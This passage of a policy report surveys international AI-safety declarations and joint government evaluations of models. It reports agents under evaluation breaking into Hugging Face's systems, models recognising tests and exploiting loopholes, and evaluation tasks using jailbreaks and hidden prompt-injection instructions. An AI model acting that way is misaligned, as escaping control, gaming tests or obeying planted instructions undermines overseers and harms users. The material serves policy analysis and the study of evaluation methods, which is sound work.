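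Because nobody can enforce the declarations, their choice of verbs matters a good deal. Critics can later ask a government for its test results if it "commits" to publish them, but a government that only "recognises the value" of publishing them has not promised to do so.

### Bletchley: shared evidence, separate policies

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union resolved to identify the AI risks that concern them all, keep their understanding of those risks up to date as models improve, and support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. Each would write its own policies. They encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but the declaration does not commit anyone to testing models or ask developers to submit them to anyone.

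The agreement was more impressive for who signed it than for what it promised. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, signed on the first day. China was absent on the second day, when the talks turned to testing, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*.

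Ten countries, the EU and ten companies went further in that second session. The UK Government published a chair's statement in which governments recognised their increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment. They planned to share the results with other countries where the model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A chair's statement is only the host's summary of a discussion, so it is an even weaker promise than a signed declaration.

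This arrangement made each country responsible for having its own developers' models tested. Eight of the ten companies were American, so other governments depended mostly on the United States to make sure the tests happened and to decide which results it could safely share. Most of the countries that had signed the declaration the day before, including India, Brazil and Kenya, had no part in the statement, although their citizens would use the same models.

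### Seoul: companies and ministers turn to thresholds

The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 produced the first promises about when a developer should stop. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define thresholds above which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the plan before the next summit, in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

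Taken literally, this is the strictest promise in any of the texts, because no government has promised to stop a model. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Some signatories also missed the deadline for publishing a plan. California later wrote a version of the idea into law.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a related promise at Seoul to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that gives terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight. The statement's signatories included the United States but not China.

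Governments find it much harder to agree on a threshold than on a risk. Every government can accept that a model should not help a terrorist make nerve gas. To set a threshold, governments also have to decide how much help is too much, how much skill to assume the person asking has, and which test would show that a model has reached the threshold. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, but governments did not adopt common thresholds there.

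A smaller group, the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley, agreed the Seoul Declaration at a session for leaders. They called for closer cooperation on AI safety and annexed a statement of intent on the science behind it. They also agreed to connect the government institutes that test models. The UK government announced that these institutes would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents" where they occur. The institutes did form a network, which was a more visible result than the promise about thresholds produced.

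### Paris and New Delhi: public interest and development

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda. Participants from more than 100 countries met in Paris in February 2025. The final statement gives priority to the public interest and to bridging digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit. The United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, did not sign because it considered the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The United States, home to the leading developers, did not sign either, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

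India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in this direction, giving more attention to economic development and access to AI. These priorities were reasonable for many governments, since a country whose schools and hospitals cannot afford AI may gain more from cheaper access than from testing whether a model can hack. But the severe risks that ministers had discussed in Seoul were no longer the main subject of the summits.

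### The call for mandatory testing

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories pointed to recent cases in which capable AI systems had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

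They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want United Nations members to explore creating an international institution.

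The signatories at Bletchley had not asked for mandatory tests. The leaders now do, but it is unclear who would make the tests mandatory. The leaders address the demand to companies, which can require tests in their own procedures but cannot bind competitors. Binding every company would take a law, and none of the leaders promised to propose one. The EU signatories are in the best position to act because the AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. In a country without such a law, a developer can refuse a government's request for a test.

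The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, the Finnish president's office said at the launch on 21 September in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The number of countries had grown to 26 by 25 September 2026, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and the statement was open to others.

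The United States and China did not sign. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were also missing on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The leaders who asked for mandatory testing therefore mostly govern countries where nobody develops frontier models, so the rule would place little burden on their own companies.

Critics in Norway called the statement toothless. Morten Goodwin, a professor, said it has no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). That is true of every text in the series, but the Call has the advantage of being specific. A parliament or a newspaper can find out whether a company let independent evaluators test a model before release, but it is hard to tell whether governments have deepened their shared understanding.

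### What an international institution would do

The institution proposed in the Call could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Standards are the easiest of these, because a committee of experts can write them and states can ignore them. Verification is much harder, because a company or its government would have to let outsiders check what a model can do or how much compute went into training it.

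Convening states would first require governments to agree on the thresholds, and someone would have to test the model and report the result. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and an American developer finds that its new model can do this. Under the Call, neither the developer nor the American government has to tell anyone. If they do, the assembled governments have about four months to get banks and hospitals to strengthen their defences before open-weight models can do the same, assuming the average lag that Epoch AI has measured continues. If the institution learns of the model only when someone uses it in an attack, the meeting comes too late to help much.

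In 2023, Ho and colleagues had already described such a body, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation that would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, suggested a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which the Chinese government wanted to base in Shanghai. The Chinese plan puts more weight on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries than on inspecting models.

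The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Call. The Council can make decisions that every UN member must follow, which would in principle solve the enforcement problem. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, as can Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Willing states could instead create an institution by treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. If the signatories of the Call did this alone, their inspectors would need permission to enter any data centre in the United States or China.

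The signatories could still use access to their markets as leverage by admitting only models that the institution had checked. This might work for the European Union, which is too large a market for most developers to abandon. It would be less effective for open-weight models, because people can download them from abroad.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that led to another text, the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This time companies signed the same document as governments.

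The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. On 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands published a list of nine states and nine companies. The states are France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Domyn, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs.

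Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are new on the Dutch list, while Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian list. In the French and Dutch versions of the text, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification, the part that would require outsiders to check a developer's claims.

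The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did any Chinese developer, nor Amazon and xAI, which had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. Two of the three companies with the most capable public models did sign. Some of the other companies that signed are not frontier developers by most definitions. For example, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators.

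The signatories promised a common evaluation framework that would focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The public repository would hold their non-sensitive findings and could also hold benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The text gives no deadline, budget or host for the repository.

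Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised a means of shutting down the models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This promise does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but did not commit to any specific action on it.

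The declaration's promise on independent evaluation is weaker than the demand in the Call. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that it has no existing arrangement to extend. The declaration also does not require testing before a model is released. It leaves safety standards to national authorities, so its promise of strict compliance means little in a country without such standards.

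The signatories also made only a partial commitment on alerts about serious incidents. They called rapid alert systems essential and committed to early warning in general terms, but on the details they only recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not specify who must warn whom, or how quickly, if a model escapes its developer's control. The signatories committed more firmly to offering confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

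CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, but fewer developers would probably have signed a text with firm limits. The promise to publish comparable findings may be the most useful part, because countries that never signed can use the findings, and anyone can check whether the repository exists.

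Smaller agreements fill in some of the practical detail. On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two governments committed to exploring closer work between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing, cybersecurity and the capabilities of advanced systems. They also wanted their national initiatives to reinforce each other in international forums. The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and the cooperation depends on available resources. The larger declarations have no such clause, although they are no more enforceable.

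### From studying risks to requiring tests

| Text | Main request | States that agreed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study the risks together, make policy separately | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Plan for outside tests before and after release | 10 and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Work out thresholds for severe risk | 27 and the EU | Yes | No |
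| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Serve the public interest and bridge digital divides | About 60 | No | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Require tests before release and explore an institution | 26 by 25 September | No | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Build a common evaluation framework and publish findings | 9 | No | No |

The requests became more demanding between 2023 and September 2026, although for a time they focused on development and access instead. The Paris Declaration then moved away from mandatory tests before release, but it gives more detail than the Call on how governments and companies should share what they learn.

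The signatories also changed a great deal. Ten of the 20 countries that launched the Call, including Norway, Finland, South Africa and Kazakhstan, had not been at Bletchley. Only five of the original 28 Bletchley countries signed the Paris Declaration: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

The table only partly supports the idea that stricter requests drove the two largest AI powers away. The United States accepted a plan for outside tests, then refused the 2025 Paris summit statement, which required no tests. A change of government in Washington explains that sequence better than the wording of the texts does. Strictness explains China's choices somewhat better, since China signed the two broadest texts and none of those about testing or thresholds.

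### Washington, Beijing and the G20

By late 2026, the American government would discuss the risks with other countries but would not sign their declarations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, but the United States did not sign. This is consistent with its voluntary approach to testing at home. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. An institution with powers of verification would be hard to reconcile with that position.

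China has supported international governance of AI since before it proposed a world organisation, and it tends to prefer forums with a broad membership in which developing countries have a large voice. It did not sign the Call, although the signatories wanted to work through the United Nations. This may be because China had no part in launching it, or because verification could expose Chinese laboratories to foreign inspectors. A Chinese company did accept the Seoul commitments, which let each developer do its own checking.

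The British government hopes to bring both countries into an agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global deal on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Japan. After the Paris meeting, the British government again presented the 2027 G20 as the place to pursue international norms, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

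The G20 has the right members, but it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text. Its communiqués are also not legally binding. A G20 demand for mandatory testing before release would require the United States to reverse its policy, which seems unlikely by 2027. A common format for reporting serious incidents would require much less of both countries, because each could keep its own rules and decide which details to withhold. It would also apply to Google, Meta and the Chinese developers of open-weight models, which the Paris Declaration does not cover.

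## How joint evaluations are carried out and what they have found

Countries that cannot agree on rules for frontier AI can still examine the evidence together. Since the Bletchley summit, experts from many countries have jointly written reports reviewing the published research. Government institutes have also run the same tests on the same models and compared their results.

### A report that governments commission but do not edit

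The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The result is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The British government commissioned the report (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*), and part of the report's secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

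According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one person to the report's advisory panel. These nominees comment on a draft, as do company staff, civil society groups and senior researchers. A writing team of more than 30 people takes up the comments it finds appropriate and has full discretion over the content. The chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

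Governments do not review the text line by line, as they do for the UN's climate panel, so Bengio's writers can work faster and include findings that a government would rather leave out. But no government has formally accepted what they write, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can point out that their country's nominee gave only technical feedback.

China nominated a panel member, but the United States did not, although its government has the most influence over the leading developers. American expertise is still well represented, since many of the writers and advisers work at American universities and research groups, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts.

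The report covers "general-purpose AI", including models behind the frontier, and narrows its subject by risk. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included, partly because the UN's new scientific panel would cover broader concerns. Narrowing the subject by risk is sensible because the writers never have to define the frontier or decide whether a particular model is close enough to the leading ones. They can also use studies of older and open-weight models, which outsiders find easier to examine.

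### What the 2026 edition concluded

The most worrying conclusion for anyone who relies on testing is that models have become harder to test reliably before release. They more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

The writers also found more evidence of actual misuse. Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools in cyberattacks. In biology the evidence was less direct. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

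Capabilities had kept improving, mainly through techniques that developers apply after the initial training. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That figure was soon outdated, and by December 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The writers thought progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate sharply.

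Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it favours combining several methods of managing risk, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and collecting incident reports, because any one of them may fail.

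### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, including education, the economy, human rights and child safety as well as security.

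A UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as complex between the panel's annual reports. The panel partly makes up for the gap between reports by also writing short briefs on single events.

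The first of these, published on 21 September, is about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. Because the agents did the damage during a test, the incident is also a warning to evaluators.

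The panel has a stronger political mandate than Bengio's writers because the UN's members created it together. That may make its findings harder for governments to dismiss, but it also exposes the panel to more pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific independence. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) objects that the definition of AI in the panel's report leaves out the people who develop and train the models, although the same report blames most harm on decisions about design and deployment. The objection matters if lawmakers copy the definition, as they have copied earlier ones.

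The two bodies are not independent checks on each other, since Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Both also depend on other people's evidence, much of it from developers. In the 2026 report, the finding about biological weapons came from the companies' own tests, and much of the evidence about cyberattacks came from their security teams. Governments that want evidence from someone other than the developer have to test models themselves or pay others to do it.

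### One model, three different scores

The institutes that evaluate AI models for governments formed an international network, usually called the Network, in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan and colleagues found three joint testing exercises that the Network had published by October 2026.

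The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint evaluation in October and November 2024, with advice from the other members. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download, on three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading questions that sometimes had no answer in the text, and knowledge questions in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models from each other, but chose them to see what happens when several countries run the same test.

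The three institutes got different scores on the mathematics problems, even though each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore recorded 89.9 percent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number from the text. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, which means that more than half of the errors it first recorded came from the test setup rather than the model.

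On the reading test, the teams' scores differed because of their methods rather than a bug. The American team refined its instructions and had the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got scores of 77.5 and 73.3. The higher score is a better estimate of what the model can do when someone makes an effort, which matters if the concern is a determined attacker. The lower scores may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, suggests reporting the range of scores across different setups.

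The model did best in English and substantially worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American institute, which ran this part, supplied worked examples only in English, and that may partly explain the gap.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second exercise, which the Network published in February 2025, dealt with safeguards. All ten members took part, though the United States only helped analyse a separate set of hacking tests. Singapore and Japan led the language tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The languages included English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with violent crime, other crime, privacy violations or copyright infringement.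 Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

There is no answer key for such answers, so a third model judged whether each one was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the answers themselves, and their decisions took precedence in the results. On average, they found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. In every language, the models stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks.

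The models were sometimes safer in another language than in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8 percent lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14 percent lower.

The automated judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, the difference was 5 percent or less. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model advised the user to consult a lawyer but also explained what the test would require. The automated judge rated this answer acceptable because of the warning, but the human reviewer disagreed.

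Errors like this can hide a difference between languages. Suppose people would accept 85 of 100 answers in English but only 70 of 100 in Telugu. If the judge is right about the English answers but wrongly accepts 15 of the bad Telugu ones, it accepts 85 in each language, and the safeguards look equally good. Something similar seems to have happened in practice. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until people reviewed them.

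The evaluators concluded that prompts need to be adapted to local law and culture as well as the local language. For example, Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers found a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there.

In the hacking tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on one France developed internally. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether language affected the model's skill.

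### Testing agents, step by step

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can take actions, such as sending a fraudulent email that a chatbot would only write. The third exercise was about how to test agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates it to 17 July 2025. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

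*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluators first collected 156 tasks on fraud and leaks. Most came from public benchmarks for chatbots or agents, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. They reworded questions such as "how can I do this" as instructions such as "do this for me".

The evaluators then prepared 132 tools that an agent could use, such as a program for searching a website. All the tools were fake and returned plausible results without doing anything, so an agent that agreed to steal money could not take any. The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into eight other languages. Tools are harder to translate than questions, because a name that changes in a task also has to change in every tool that uses it. Some tools failed because of inconsistent translations.

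Next, Singapore ran two models as agents. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller, with open weights. The report does not name them. For each task, the agent planned, chose a tool, read the result and decided what to do next, until it gave a final answer. The software recorded every step, because an agent can do something harmful along the way and still finish with a harmless message.

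The tasks fell into three groups, and each group had its own definition of a pass:

- Some users asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- Some users made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not carry out the hidden instruction, but failed if it refused the innocent request.
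- Some requests were innocent but risky or unclear, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

Finally, two other models judged the full record of each attempt, and people at the institutes did the same in their own languages. After the second exercise, reviewers had asked not to see the automated verdict while making their own, so this time Singapore kept the automated and human verdicts separate.

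### What the agents did

Human reviewers judged that Model A passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B about 23 percent. Their best results in any one language were about 57 percent and 35 percent, respectively. These rates are far below those for chatbots in the second exercise, which suggests that safeguards work less well when a model can take actions. However, the two exercises used different models and tasks, so little can be concluded from the size of the drop.

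The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. In the third group, an agent that could not get a tool to work failed the task, even though it had harmed nobody. Such breakdowns affected about 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English. An agent may also avoid harm only because it is bad at using its tools. A more capable version of the same model might pass more of the tests but do more damage when it fails. France addressed part of this with alternative instructions that had the judge also check whether the tools had worked.

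Small differences between languages are not reliable either. Each model attempted each task once in each language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 percent, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points in either direction, if the tasks are a fair sample of the risk. Results were slightly better in English overall, at about 40 percent, but this was true for Model A, not Model B.

The automated judges did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the reviewers. In one task, the judges classified a user's request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as innocent. In another, a judge detected that the agent had begun the harmful task but still labeled its response an outright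 refusal.

Human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had caused harm, for instance when it sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. If institutes in different countries judge such cases differently, apparent differences in how agents behave across languages may come from the reviewers.

Some agents also showed signs of recognising that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for a US social security number application, then called the task an "exercise" that people should use responsibly. In the English tests, reviewers counted at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. Many of these cases were due to unrealistic tools. More realistic tools would probably help, but more capable models may notice subtler clues.

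### How settings change a hacking score

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F in the report, on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks. In each task, the agent had to break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. A program can check the text automatically, so there were no disagreements between judges. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the records.

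The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts on the easier benchmark, Intercode, and 10.5 percent on the harder one, Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5 and 8.2 percent, respectively. A success rate for "hacking tasks" can therefore be badly misleading if it doesn't name the benchmark.

The evaluators then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Model E often used up its tokens repeating the same failed plan, while Model F tended to give up early. Removing one of the main tools reduced success only slightly, because the agents did the same work with another.

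Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a clearer effect. When evaluators raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by 39 percent. Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reverses the two models' results. Three separate analyses in the full report point to Model E, so the summary probably mixed up the labels.

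Faults in the tests also affected the results. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, so the tests did not cause all of these failures. Even so, a government that read only the final score could have underestimated the models' abilities.

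Average success rates can also understate what a model can do. Model F solved 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. The number of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts is more useful for judging danger.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, unnamed; at least three with open weights |
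| Institutes | 3, with advice from others | 10 | 9 |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 harmful or tricky prompts per language; hacking | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Scoring | Automatic, against known answers | One automated judge and people | Two automated judges and people; automatic for hacking |
| Disagreement between judges and people | Not applicable | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |
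| Main result | Mathematics scores of 89.9% to 96.4% before correction | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks passed |

### Far from the frontier, and after release

The exercises provide good evidence about testing methods but little about frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B, used in the first exercise, was among the best open-weight models of 2024, but the models in the second were smaller or less capable than the leading closed ones. The evaluators did not name the models in the third, so outsiders cannot tell how close the closed one was to the frontier. Withholding the names makes sense in a study of methods, but it prevents customers and regulators from using the results to put pressure on a developer.

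Hacking was the only severe risk the institutes tested in the three exercises, and they mostly used public puzzles that are much easier than breaking into a defended network. They did not test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether it could escape human control. The language problems may well extend to those risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, and says more work remains on how cultural differences affect weapons and cyber risks.

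No release decision appears to have depended on the exercises. Developers had already released the models named in the reports, and the Network said in February 2025 that the results should not be taken to show whether a system was safe to release.

The British and American institutes came closer to a real safety check when they worked as a pair. In late 2024 they tested two of the most capable models of the time, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, before the developers released them. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to get round Claude's safeguards. For hacking, the American institute used public challenges, and the British institute used a set that included many private ones. o1 did better than earlier models on the American challenges, but worse than the best earlier model on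 some of the British ones.

Either result alone would have been misleading, which is a good reason to have two institutes test the same model. But the tests were voluntary and short, and the developers kept the final decision on release. The tests were also arranged between two governments, so the Network's other members took no part.

### Dropping "safety" from the name

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members had "re-focused" their work on the science of evaluation to build trust and support confident adoption of AI. NIST, the US standards agency, gave a more political reason for taking part in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*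 (2026), saying it wanted to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Under the new name, members no longer present preventing harm as their main shared purpose. This probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since its government was hostile to international safety rules but interested in technical standards. The United States had not taken part in the third exercise, but it hosted the members' meeting that December. The work itself changed less than the new name suggests, because the exercises had been about methods from the start. The mention of authoritarian influence does make it harder to imagine China joining.

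Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers existing automated tests and draws heavily on a draft American standard.

Much of the advice addresses problems that the exercises exposed. Evaluators should decide what to measure before they start and use the same scoring rules for every model. They may adapt the instructions to each model if the aim is to measure its best performance. They should run each question several times, compare automated judges with people on a representative sample, and keep full records of settings and answers. They should also look for signs that a model cheated or recognised the test.

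An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until a model does well on a set of questions can end up with a score that applies only to those questions. To avoid this, the guidance also suggests trying things out on a handful of questions, using 70 to 80 percent of the rest to improve the setup, and keeping 20 to 30 percent for a final test that nobody looks at in advance. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb because the method works best with a large set. If the evaluators in the third exercise had kept back a quarter of their 156 tasks, the final test would have had 39 tasks, and a pass rate of 50 percent would have had a margin of error of about 16 points.

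The members' guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist experts, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do before, which is the central question about biological weapons. It also does not explain how to interpret results. The Paris signatories promised a common framework covering hacking, weapons and loss of control, so they will have to write most of it themselves.

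Evaluators have no established way to detect that a model recognises a test if its output doesn't mention this. Members also haven't agreed what an evaluator with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers, in one of which the French institute suggests that such an evaluator begin with the decision the test should inform and ask which results would change it. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break through safeguards. Members plan to work on agents next, a year after the third exercise showed how difficult they are to test.

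## Who gets to test a model before release

In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested two leading models before release because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let them. Developers still decide whether to give the British institute, AISI, access. For a few weeks in autumn 2026, however, the American government wanted new models kept from AISI until its own testers had finished. A joint evaluation of an American model therefore needs the developer's permission and may also need the American government's, at least informally.

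### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

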